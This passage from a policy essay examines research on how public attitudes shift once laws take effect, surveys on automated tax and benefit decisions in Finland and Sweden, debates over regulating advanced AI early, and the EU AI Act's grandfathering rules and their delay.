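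Students who thought the law was certain were more favourable than the control group (standardised coefficient 0.26), while those who thought it was only likely were less favourable (−0.18), though the second effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects were larger among students who often drove in the city (0.41 and −0.40), and neither appeared among those who rarely drove there.

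The second experiment, with 258 American residents, was about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who expected a definite ban in the United States said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still reject the ban said it mattered more, even if rejection was unlikely. For participants who read the same information about India, the certainty of the ban made no significant difference. This counts against the explanation that people simply assume a law nobody opposes must be a good one, since they could assume the same about an Indian law. The reported statistics imply that the combination of certainty and country accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in answers, leaving aside the separate effect of each.

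The experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second, so the true effects could be much smaller. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, qualified the earlier findings. They found that people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy if nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or if something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. Three of the four researchers had also run the earlier experiments, so this isn't an independent replication.

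If the theory is right, doubts should be greatest while a bill is pending and decline once it has passed. Laurin and colleagues counted a time-limited restriction as uncertain, so opposition should also last longer under a law with a sunset clause than under a permanent one. That would help anyone who wants a real review at the deadline, but people would be less content in the meantime. However, the experiments tested only uncertainty about whether a law would pass, and no participant read about a law that would later expire.

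### Attitudes before and after a change takes effect

In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) surveyed people shortly before and shortly after three expected real-world changes took effect, and found more rationalisation afterwards in all three cases.

The smallest study was about a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, it sampled 29 residents before the ban took effect and 50 different residents in the following week, all recruited by Laurin through Facebook. The second group was more positive about the ban, but with so few people, a few keen environmentalists could have accounted for much of the difference.

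The Ontario study, about a law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, had a better design. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, smokers first estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. Laurin asked 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and another 121 two days after. The first group gave much the same answers as before, but the second remembered smoking less there than they had first estimated, as if the law had not taken much away from them.

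The largest study, which Laurin preregistered, followed 621 Americans from December 2016 until just after Donald Trump's inauguration. Participants were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him as to become more negative. This was also true of people who had preferred another candidate and of people who disliked his performance at the inauguration. The ratio shows which way people moved but not how far, so the average change could have been slight. The last survey took place within three days of the inauguration, so the study did not measure attitudes a year later.

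Laurin concluded that polls taken before a policy takes effect overestimate the opposition afterwards. This probably holds for a city's planned smoking ban, but it applies less well to retrospective legalisation, because people rationalised in response to a change in their situation. When Finland's law took effect in May 2023, the tax office's computers had been deciding cases since the 1990s, and most taxpayers would have noticed no difference. If people rationalised automated tax decisions at all, they had reason to do so when the decisions began, largely regardless of whether they were legal.

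The effect also differs between issues. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin points out that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes changed less after the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage.

### A change in what people think others believe

*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) separated people's own opinions from their beliefs about what most other people think, which psychologists call perceived social norms. Opinion polls often confuse the two.

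The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* describes an experiment in which more than 1,600 people read an article about the case before the June 2015 ruling. Some read that the court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others that it probably would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were also more supportive themselves.

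The real ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. Participants' perception of public support rose sharply right after the decision, but their own opinions did not change, according to members of the research team in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* Liberals and conservatives showed the same pattern. The survey is better evidence of what a legal decision does in practice, because participants in the experiment answered just after reading a single article, without the arguments and news coverage that surround a real ruling.

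People who think they are in a minority may keep an objection to themselves. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 benefit applicants dislike automated decisions, and that each will complain only if they believe at least half of the others agree. Before a statute passes, they think 60 per cent agree, and all 600 complain. Afterwards they think only 40 per cent agree, and nobody complains. An official who counts complaints would conclude that the law had ended the doubt, although all 600 still object. If a scandal then showed them how many others felt the same, the complaints could return within days.

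Tankard and Paluck did not measure whether people went quiet, so this last step is an inference. A statute on administrative procedure also probably changes perceived norms less than a famous court ruling does. The marriage decision was widely reported in the United States, whereas the Finnish parliament approved its law on automated decisions without a speech. A signal from the law also cannot explain why hardly anyone questioned automation in the Finnish consultations, because these took place before it passed.

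Over a longer period, laws may also change private attitudes. Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other states and Washington, D.C., followed before the Supreme Court ruled. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research in which anti-gay bias fell more steeply in states that had passed the change themselves. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, takes this as evidence that policy can alter attitudes. But states chose when to legislate, and those where attitudes were already changing fastest had the most reason to do so. People might also be more persuaded by a law from their own state legislature than by one imposed by a distant court, in which case national statutes on automation would be somewhat more persuasive than the panel suggests.

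### Experiments on automated public decisions

Studies of automated decisions are more directly relevant to tax software than studies of marriage or smoking. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment with about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and court risk assessments for bail. In some versions people did the work, while in others AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. Further versions described the same benefits but added a warning that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its human expertise, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

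The benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also made people feel less in control, by about a third of a point. With any of the three warnings, trust fell below its level in the version with human officials, and people felt much less in control.

| Version | Average feeling of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.5 |
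| AI with benefits, but hard to reverse | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to understand | 5.43 |

After the warnings, about two thirds of participants wanted the state to use less AI. People who read that the arrangement would be hard to reverse liked it less. This does not necessarily contradict the work on rationalisation, because the two experiments presented permanence differently. Laurin and colleagues told drivers that a safety measure was certain to come, while Wuttke and colleagues described the loss of human expertise as a danger, in a scenario that participants could still reject. All three warnings had almost the same effect, so people may have been responding to bad news in general rather than to irreversibility.

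The experiment therefore suggests that public support for a system can depend on people not having thought about its drawbacks. It doesn't show that lock-in itself makes people distrustful. Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for a process in which early efficiency gains encourage wider use, which in time makes the problems more visible.

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports randomised experiments by Finnish researchers with 842 senior public administrators and 3,245 citizens on automated decision-making in child protection. Both groups found it more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when people kept some discretion over the decision, safeguards that a statute could require. The effects were larger among the administrators, so officials who judge a safeguard by how much it reassures them may overestimate how much it will reassure the public.

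A right to appeal afterwards seems to have less effect than human discretion in the decision itself. Researchers from Germany and France asked people about AI in decisions on welfare benefits, and told some of them that they could appeal to a human official. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that this raised trust slightly but hardly changed what people thought of using AI. The Finnish participants may have responded more strongly because discretion affects the decision itself, while an appeal only helps after a bad decision. The subjects and countries also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

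The same researchers found that people who depend on benefits were the most sceptical of automated decisions (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Automatically disadvantaged?*, 2025). People who did not receive benefits were bad at guessing what recipients thought, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. A survey of the whole population can therefore show broad acceptance while most of the people affected object. Recipients' scepticism also makes the theory of rationalisation harder to apply, because that theory predicts that the people most affected will rationalise the most, at least once they see no way out.

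In *Balancing automation and discretion*, a smaller study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. They dealt with AI alone, with AI under human supervision, or with a person whom AI advised. Their ratings showed no significant differences, which is unsurprising with about 14 people per arrangement. But in interviews, participants said they valued human involvement and wanted supervision that was more than symbolic. A law that makes an official formally responsible might therefore not satisfy them, even if it satisfies lawyers.

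These experiments tested things a statute can require, such as transparency or human discretion, and their results suggest that the content of a law matters to people. None of them varied whether a statute authorised the system, so it is still an open question whether the mere existence of a law matters too.

### Swedish surveys after legalisation

Sweden has the most useful series of surveys on automated official decisions. *Attityder till automatiserat beslutsfattande i offentlig sektor* (Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, 2025) reports results from a national survey that has repeatedly asked people whether they knew that computers make some public decisions. The share who did not know was 80 per cent in 2018, 78 per cent in 2019, 80 per cent in 2022 and 77 per cent in 2024. Chance alone could produce changes of about two or three points.

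More than three quarters of respondents were still unaware of automation in 2024, so the laws of 2018 and 2022 evidently didn't make it common knowledge. People who don't know that a computer decides their case can't rationalise the practice or be relieved that it is lawful.

In a 2019 regional survey, when national agencies were already permitted to automate decisions, 64 per cent of people in western Sweden thought it would be bad if computers took over more decisions at public authorities, and 12 per cent thought it would be good. Denk, Hedström and colleagues (2020), in *Medborgarnas inställning till automatiskt beslutsfattande*, also found that critics outnumbered supporters by 72 percentage points among people who were very worried that automation would destroy jobs, but by only 12 points among those who were not worried about this at all. Provisions on legal basis or appeals would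 do little to address objections about employment.

The 2024 survey asked about particular decisions. It went to a random sample of 3,750 residents, of whom 1,801 answered. The table combines people who agreed fully or partly, using the figures in Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk's *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*

| Statement about decisions by computer | Tax returns | Citizenship | Income support |
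|---|---|---|---|
| They are appropriate | 77% | 25% | 29% |
| They are more legally secure | 72% | 36% | 46% |
| They are more impartial | 79% | 65% | 67% |
| They take less account of people's situation | 75% | 76% | 75% |

Sweden's legal permission was general by then, so it cannot explain why acceptance was about 50 points higher for tax than for the other two. People were equally convinced in all three fields that computers take less account of individual circumstances (last row), but for tax most of them did not seem to mind. This resembles the line that Finnish, German and Estonian legislators drew when they excluded decisions requiring judgment or discretion. A statute that follows the same line may appear to have increased acceptance when it only permits what people would have accepted anyway.

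At least 54 per cent of respondents approved of automated tax decisions without having known that computers make public decisions. This is the smallest possible overlap between the 77 per cent who approved and the 77 per cent who had not known. Laurin's theory would predict that people approve of what they live with, but these respondents cannot have been reconciling themselves to automated decisions they had never heard of. Long habit could still have influenced them, since Swedes have become used to signing returns that the tax agency has already filled in.

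Trust in the agency is another plausible explanation. When the same survey asked people in 2023 to rate ten authorities, the tax agency ranked highest and the migration agency, which handles citizenship, ranked lowest. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, draws on several public administration studies to report that trust in AI depends on trust in the institution using it. If so, the same legal permission could reassure people when one agency uses it and alarm them when another does.

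Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. The news service idw reports that Anne Kaun and colleagues found Estonians and Swedes more positive about automation than Germans. Sweden's law is also more permissive than Germany's general rule, but the difference in attitudes could just as well have caused the difference in law as resulted from it. Sweden has had no scandal on the scale of Robodebt or the Dutch childcare benefits affair, so its surveys cannot measure how long distrust lasts after one.

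### The study that nobody has done

No study appears to have measured attitudes to an automated public system before and after its legalisation. The Swedish series comes closest, but it began after parliament had passed the national law, and its repeated question is about awareness rather than attitudes.

Comparing attitudes before and after legalisation would not be enough to show the law's effect, because attitudes to the technology also change for other reasons. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in two waves about how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make various decisions, and found less acceptance in the second. If a parliament had legalised automated decisions between the waves, the law might have looked unpopular even if it had reassured some people. Retrospective legalisation often follows criticism from an ombudsman or a court.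 That criticism could lower trust just before the first survey and make the statute look more reassuring than it was.

An experiment that told a random half of participants about the statute would separate its effect from the effects of these other changes. If about half of people accept an automated benefit decision without this information, the experiment would need roughly 1,600 participants in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Most experiments on automated decisions so far have had fewer participants, but a national survey could recruit enough.

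The participants should include enough benefit recipients to analyse separately, and the researchers should ask each person whether they accept the decision, whether they think others would, and whether they would complain about it. If a statute reduced complaints and made people more likely to think others would accept the decision, but left their own acceptance unchanged, it would have discouraged objections without persuading people. Austria would suit such an experiment, combined with repeated surveys, because its lower house approved fully automated decisions only in September 2026 and many offices have yet to introduce them.

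## The arguments over regulating advanced AI early

Parliaments that legalised automated tax and benefit decisions could examine software that had been in use for years before they wrote the law. Legislators who want to regulate advanced AI have much less evidence, because the most capable models change within months and even their developers may not know everything a new model can do.

### The Collingridge dilemma

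The Collingridge dilemma comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by the British scholar David Collingridge. The dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone can foresee its effects, and by the time they are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, add that AI makes the dilemma worse because legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change (the "pacing problem").

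Both sides of the debate about AI can use the dilemma, either to argue for waiting because little is known at the start, or to argue for acting early because change is hard later. Which side is right depends on whether acting too early or waiting too long would do more harm.

Suppose that changing a technology costs 10 now and 60 in five years. A law passed now has a 50 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and one passed in five years has a 10 per cent chance. If a bad law does damage of 40 before parliament corrects it, acting now has an expected cost of 30 (10 plus half of 40) and waiting has an expected cost of 64 (60 plus a tenth of 40). If parliament can't correct the law and the damage rises to 200, the expected costs are 110 for acting now and 80 for waiting. Any harm the technology does during the five years adds to the cost of waiting.

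In this made-up example, the better choice depends on how easily parliament can correct a bad law. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to fix, and this advice is sensible for laws as well as machines.

### The case that early rules lock in mistakes

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislators should mostly hold back. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that new technologies rarely need new laws and that hasty laws do lasting damage.

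Dickinson starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand the sensors, the software, and how much risk people in different places will accept for convenience. He points out that researchers have studied alcohol for at least a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful. He thinks legislators have even less chance of getting generative AI right, and that a statute turns their guess into a rule and punishes people who try something else.

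Large companies also influence legislators' guesses. They have more at stake in the details of a law than any individual voter, and legislators rely on them for technical knowledge. These companies tend to recommend standards that they already meet but that smaller competitors may find difficult. When Mississippi required social media platforms to check users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating there.

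Once a rule is in force, changing it takes a long time. Updating a rule can require so many procedures that an agency leaves the old one in place or issues informal guidance instead, a problem Dickinson calls "ossification".

One of his examples is California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, and lobbyists helped soften the text. This is good evidence that companies shape early rules, but it is poor evidence of lock-in because California's voters strengthened the act two years later and created an agency to enforce it.

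Dickinson would rather rely on general laws against fraud, negligence and defamation, and let courts apply them to new facts. For example, ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been imprisoned for bribery. Under American defamation law, as Dickinson reads it, a developer can be liable for such a statement without any law about AI if it designed the model carelessly or keeps publishing the falsehood after learning of it.

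He admits that some cases are harder. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to find the mistake that made it swerve. Courts could then hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, as they already do for some defective products.

This approach is convincing for harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay, but much less so for a disaster that would cost more than any company owns, because damages beyond what would bankrupt a company add no further deterrence. Court rulings can also be path-dependent, as Hathaway's work on precedent shows, though judges at least rule on actual events.

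### Printing presses, comic books and lifts

In Dickinson's historical examples, people admire a new technology, come to fear it and then regulate it. The Catholic Church first called printing a "divine art", but later required approval for new books and kept an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and had censors read books before publication.

These restrictions were severe but not early. Rome issued its first general index in 1559, about a century after Gutenberg began printing. By then the authorities knew well what printed books could do and wanted to suppress some of it, so knowing more about the technology would not have made their rules milder. Some of these rules lasted much longer than others. England's licensing law was temporary and ended in 1695 when parliament did not renew it, whereas the Church kept its index until 1966.

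Comic books are an awkward example for an argument about legislation. In 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. Publishers feared a federal law, so they adopted their own Comics Code, which restricted American comics for decades. Slow legislative procedure cannot explain why the code lasted, because the publishers could have changed it themselves.

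Lifts fit the argument better, because legislators regulated the engineering. A New York department store installed the first passenger lift in 1857. Courts at first applied ordinary negligence rules to accidents, but legislatures later specified the strength of ropes, the type of brakes and who could operate a lift. In 1901, Minnesota required licensed attendants in cities of more than 50,000 people, which suited the attendants' union. Requiring an attendant could delay automatic lifts. Dickinson's account does not establish that Minnesota's law did so, and the law came 44 years after the first passenger lift.

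The three cases are therefore better evidence that legislators overreact than that early rules fix a technology's course. All three are also cases where the fear now looks exaggerated. A history of technologies that people feared too little would give the opposite impression.

### Rules based on cost and computing power

A narrower argument against early rules is that the technical measures they use soon become outdated. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, illustrate the problem with California's SB 1047, a bill the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. It would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then one of the best reasoning models. The final training run for the model R1 was built on had apparently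 cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so it understates the cost of developing R1, but the bill's threshold would still have looked out of date within months.

Other laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. Suppose that developing a certain dangerous ability takes $100 million of computation today, that better methods halve the amount needed every year, and that the price of computation halves every two years. After two years, developers need a quarter of the computation at half the price, so the ability costs them $12.5 million. A law that set its limit at today's cost or amount of computation would no longer cover the cheapest model with that ability. A training run that uses the original amount would now cost $50 million, so a compute threshold would also begin to apply to smaller companies.

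Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because agencies can update a definition faster than legislatures can amend a statute. Agencies may be slow as well if Dickinson is right about ossification, but they are probably still faster than Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023. However, flexible definitions make the law less predictable. Earlier versions of SB 1047 left more to a regulator, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the cost limit to reassure start-ups.

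However, a bad or outdated rule causes lock-in only if it keeps affecting what people build or buy. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping in the United States, and the personal computer soon made most of it irrelevant. The law did not account for computers, but it didn't stop people from using them.

### The case that waiting locks things in too

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and public health experts warned about the lead within two years. Refiners and carmakers nevertheless developed fuels and engines that depended on lead, and the United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. The government had left the choice to the companies, and their choice became very hard to reverse.

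Economists who study the economy as a complex system, as Arthur later did at the Santa Fe Institute, would expect something similar with AI. Developers, customers and suppliers adapt to one another and can settle into an arrangement that none of them chose. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls early choices that leave lasting traces in later AI systems "foundational imprints". They include what data a company trains its models on, which instructions those models prioritise, and whether outsiders can download them. A few companies make most of these choices, and the public has little say in them.

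Jedlička describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure how long the imprints last. Developers replace their models often and can drop a design that no longer suits them. An imprint probably lasts longer if other companies have built products that depend on it, or if developers train new models on the output of old ones.

His concept also covers government decisions. For example, some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, which is consistent with China's content rules. If later models inherit this behaviour, an early rule will have shaped them just as a company's choice would. The argument therefore supports caring about early decisions, whoever makes them, more than it supports regulating early.

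Jedlička's railway example also shows how hard it is to tell what a law contributed. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 made the narrower of two competing gauges, or distances between the rails, standard for most new passenger lines. But about seven times as much track already used the narrower gauge, so it was likely to prevail anyway. The act did not eliminate the broader gauge either, and some of it remained in use until 1892.

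Supporters of waiting often cite the internet, which flourished while the American government left it largely alone. IGCC's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, an analysis from a University of California research institute, argues that the internet's basic protocols came from publicly designed frameworks. Governments could therefore still influence it through regulation, technical standards and their own purchasing, even as companies rushed onto it in the early 1990s. The analysis concludes that this arrangement has since broken down. If that is right, leaving AI alone would not repeat the experience of the internet, because private companies own the most advanced models and decide how they work.

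Legislators can also pass laws that delay regulation. In 2025, Congress considered barring the states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, which would have made the absence of rules as hard to change as any rule. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it partly because Congress passes so few laws that it would probably not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws with federal ones.

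### Whether timing and design are to blame

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that a country does not have to choose between regulation and innovation. She argues that Europe's strict digital rules do not explain why it has fallen behind the United States, because American companies have other advantages, such as deeper capital markets and better access to skilled immigrants.

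Dickinson still cites Bradford on how hasty or poorly timed rules can lock in early designs, and how to avoid this. Both agree that bad rules can cause lock-in. Bradford sees this as a reason to improve the timing and design of regulation, but Dickinson doubts that legislatures can do so reliably, because they will still lack knowledge and depend on large companies for advice.

Europe's record gives each of them some support. The think tank CERRE looked at several industries in *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) and found that strict rules helped some European firms in chemicals and green technology, where the rules rewarded abilities the firms already had. In digital technology, Europe often exported its rules without producing companies that could compete worldwide. Well-designed rules may therefore work only where an industry is already strong.

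Dickinson cites research that found fewer new apps after the GDPR took effect. Losing useful apps is a real harm to innovation, but it is not evidence of lock-in, because it does not show that the remaining developers are stuck with one design.

A report from Georgetown Law (2025) accepts much of Dickinson's diagnosis but recommends the opposite. It describes American regulation as slow, poorly suited to experiments and hard to revisit when new information arrives, and it recommends letting regulators act sooner and try things out. That makes sense if regulators can drop an experiment that fails, but the French camera trial shows how easily a government can extend one instead.

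### Designs, categories and institutions

People in this debate discuss the "lock-in" of at least three things: technical designs, regulatory categories and institutions. Each becomes hard to change for different reasons.

Increasing returns, as in Arthur's model, can lock in a technical design such as a railway gauge, with or without a law. Changing the design then means replacing the equipment.

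The first draft of the EU AI Act sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, which did not work for a general-purpose model that can write a poem or assess a job application. The European Parliament responded with separate rules for such models. *Adaptive Regulation* argues that this was possible only because the act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That is probably too strong, since the EU can amend its laws, but an amendment would have taken longer. By then, companies would also have spent money complying with the old categories and might have defended them.

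Institutions such as agencies, auditors and reporting routines last because people work in them and rely on what they produce, even after the original reason for them has weakened. An institution can last without freezing the design of the technology it regulates. The Catholic Church's index of banned books survived for four centuries while printing technology changed enormously.

Dickinson's knowledge problem applies most strongly to laws that prescribe a design, because an engineer may find a better one next year. A cost threshold like the one in SB 1047 lets developers choose their designs, but it could entrench a category that no longer matches the danger. An agency can become entrenched too, but unlike a fixed category, it may be able to notice and correct a mistake.

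### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course called radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but quickly acquire the information, staff and legal powers to regulate competently if that becomes necessary. This approach accepts some risk of creating lasting institutions to avoid premature rules.

The case for regulating advanced AI early rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. The third is that their military uses will eventually require some government oversight. The fourth is that building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist. Someone who rejects the first assumption has much less reason to see the others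 as urgent.

Their proposals are mainly for the United States:

- Developers would publish information about how they manage risks and report sensitive details, such as the results of safety tests, to the federal government in confidence. Auditors would later check whether they follow their own policies.
- Employees could warn the government about serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if their company had broken no law.
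- Congress would put the federal centre that tests AI models, CAISI, on a statutory basis and give it more money. Agencies would pay specialists better and could call on a reserve of outside experts in an emergency.
- The government would write voluntary security standards to protect models from theft, and could make them a condition of federal contracts.
- Agencies would set up secure ways to share information with one another and with allied governments.
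- Where rules are needed, legislators would keep them flexible, for instance by writing "if-then" rules that take effect only after a specified event.
- Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach.

The proposal on employees addresses a gap in general law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. Winter and Bullock think releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who objected would have had no violation to report. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents.

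They consider the burden on companies negligible. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. This estimate includes sending the report but not preparing it, though large developers already do much of the preparation.

Winter and Bullock would also let governments spend almost without limit, and would accept a 95 per cent chance that the money is wasted. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of success. It is worth trying if success would be worth more than $20 billion, which is plausible for a technology on this scale. But this assumes that an unsuccessful programme does no harm. If the programme also has a 5 per cent chance of doing $20 billion of damage, the expected harm cancels the expected benefit of a $20 billion success, leaving only the cost. Winter and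 Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, so their argument depends on being able to recognise these in advance.

### What preparation could make permanent

New agencies and reporting duties create groups that want to keep them. Officials would have careers in AI oversight, auditors would have clients for legally required audits, and the independent testing organisations that Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidise would depend on the subsidy. Large developers might also defend reporting duties once they had paid for the staff to meet them, because newcomers would still face that expense.

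The lighter rules already seem to suit established companies. Winter and Bullock note that state transparency laws mostly require documents similar to those that leading developers already published voluntarily. Dickinson would see this as companies turning their own practice into the legal standard. More favourably, legislators may have chosen a cheap requirement that companies had shown to be feasible. Either way, a rule that formalises existing practice is another form of retrospective legalisation and changes little at first.

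Winter and Bullock respond to a related worry, that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Their answer is close supervision by elected politicians. That supervision could prevent some abuses, but people who depend on an agency can lobby the same politicians to keep the agency.

Such support seems to take time to develop. Developers asked for changes to the Biden administration's reporting rule but did not object to the basic idea, yet the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A new institution may be more likely to disappear before it is useful than to outlive its purpose.

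Reporting duties can also affect later rules without anyone intending it. If companies report on each model separately, officials will learn a lot about models and less about how a company combines them or what customers do with them. When legislators write substantive rules, they will probably regulate what the reports covered.

Delaying those rules also has consequences, because companies will keep selling their systems and customers will reorganise their work around them. By the time the government has enough information to act, it may face the same problem that Finland's parliament faced with its tax software. Congress also rarely legislates, as Winter and Bullock themselves point out, so a well-informed agency may still have no power to act.

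If-then rules are meant to solve this by settling the response in advance, but legislators have to choose the trigger while they still know little. A numerical trigger, such as a test score, can become outdated like a compute threshold. If an agency decides when the condition has been met, the rule can adapt, but unelected officials then make a decision of great economic importance.

If the reporting duties had an expiry date, legislators would have to decide whether to keep them, but a dispute like the one over renewing section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act could cause the duties to lapse just as the reports began to show something alarming.

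## What has happened to the first AI laws

The United States, the European Union and Colorado each adopted broad AI rules in 2023 or 2024, early enough that the arguments about timing can be tested against what happened next. By December 2026, President Trump had revoked the US rules, the EU had postponed its most demanding ones, and Colorado had repealed its act before it applied. None proved prohibitively hard to change, but each left something behind, such as a legal definition, a government office or a number that other legislators copied.

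### The EU AI Act's categories

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for:

- It bans a few practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters.
- It allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. Some have sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, scoring creditworthiness or deciding who gets a public benefit. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Providers have to manage the risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it.
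- It requires openness about certain other uses. For example, chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
- It leaves most remaining systems almost free of duties.

General-purpose models have a separate chapter.

Public authorities still need a national statute to make automated decisions, because the act does not give them a legal basis for doing so. The Finnish tax and benefit software should be unaffected, because the act leaves out purely rule-based systems, as Finland had wanted.

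### Old systems under Article 111

Article 111 contains the act's grandfathering rules. The table follows the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| System already on the market or in use | Cut-off date | What its operators must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system with a sensitive use | 2 December 2027 | Nothing new unless its design changes significantly |
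| High-risk system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Nothing new unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Same cut-off dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Component of a large EU database | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates images, sound, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

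The bans apply to old and new systems alike.

A private bank may therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely, while a benefits office must make a comparable system comply by August 2030. The stricter rule for public authorities is sensible because people cannot choose another benefits office, but it still gives those authorities six years from the act's entry into force. Finland gave its authorities 18 months to meet most of its new conditions, although these were probably easier to meet.

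EU countries share the large databases for borders, visas, asylum and criminal records. Their users are also public authorities, and the people recorded in them are often foreigners who can't vote in the EU. The act gives these databases the latest deadline. The extra time for general-purpose models probably matters least, since developers will have replaced most models released before August 2025 by the time it runs out.

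The exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, explains that if a supplier lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off date, it may keep selling identical units without new obligations. A company that first sells its recruitment software in November 2027 could still be selling it under the old rules in 2032, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to comply with the new rules from its first sale.

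Exempting old designs but not new ones gives suppliers a reason not to improve their products. Suppose full compliance would cost a supplier €300,000 and a better design would earn it an extra €200,000. The supplier would keep the old design, but would switch if both designs were exempt or neither was. American air pollution law had a similar effect from the 1970s, when stricter standards for new power plants gave owners a reason to keep old ones running.

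Article 111 is the clearest way the AI Act could lock in a technical design. The effect may be small, because suppliers of learned systems update them often and customers may refuse to buy old ones. The effect also depends on what regulators count as a significant design change. If retraining a system on new data does not count, suppliers can improve their products and keep the exemption.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

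The Commission proposed the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The regulation is separate from the proposed changes to data protection law, which the EU is still negotiating.

The official reason was that standards bodies had not yet finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and some countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. The Commission had originally proposed something close to an if-then rule, under which the high-risk rules would start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on set dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and made those latest dates the fixed start dates.

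The start date of the rules for sensitive uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and that of the rules for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 111 uses the same dates as cut-offs for its exemption, so new systems that reach the market during the extra months can also qualify.

The 2030 deadline for public authorities has not changed since the 2024 act, although Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists it among the new deadlines. Because the rules for new systems now start later, old public systems with sensitive uses have two years and eight months longer to comply than new ones, down from four years.

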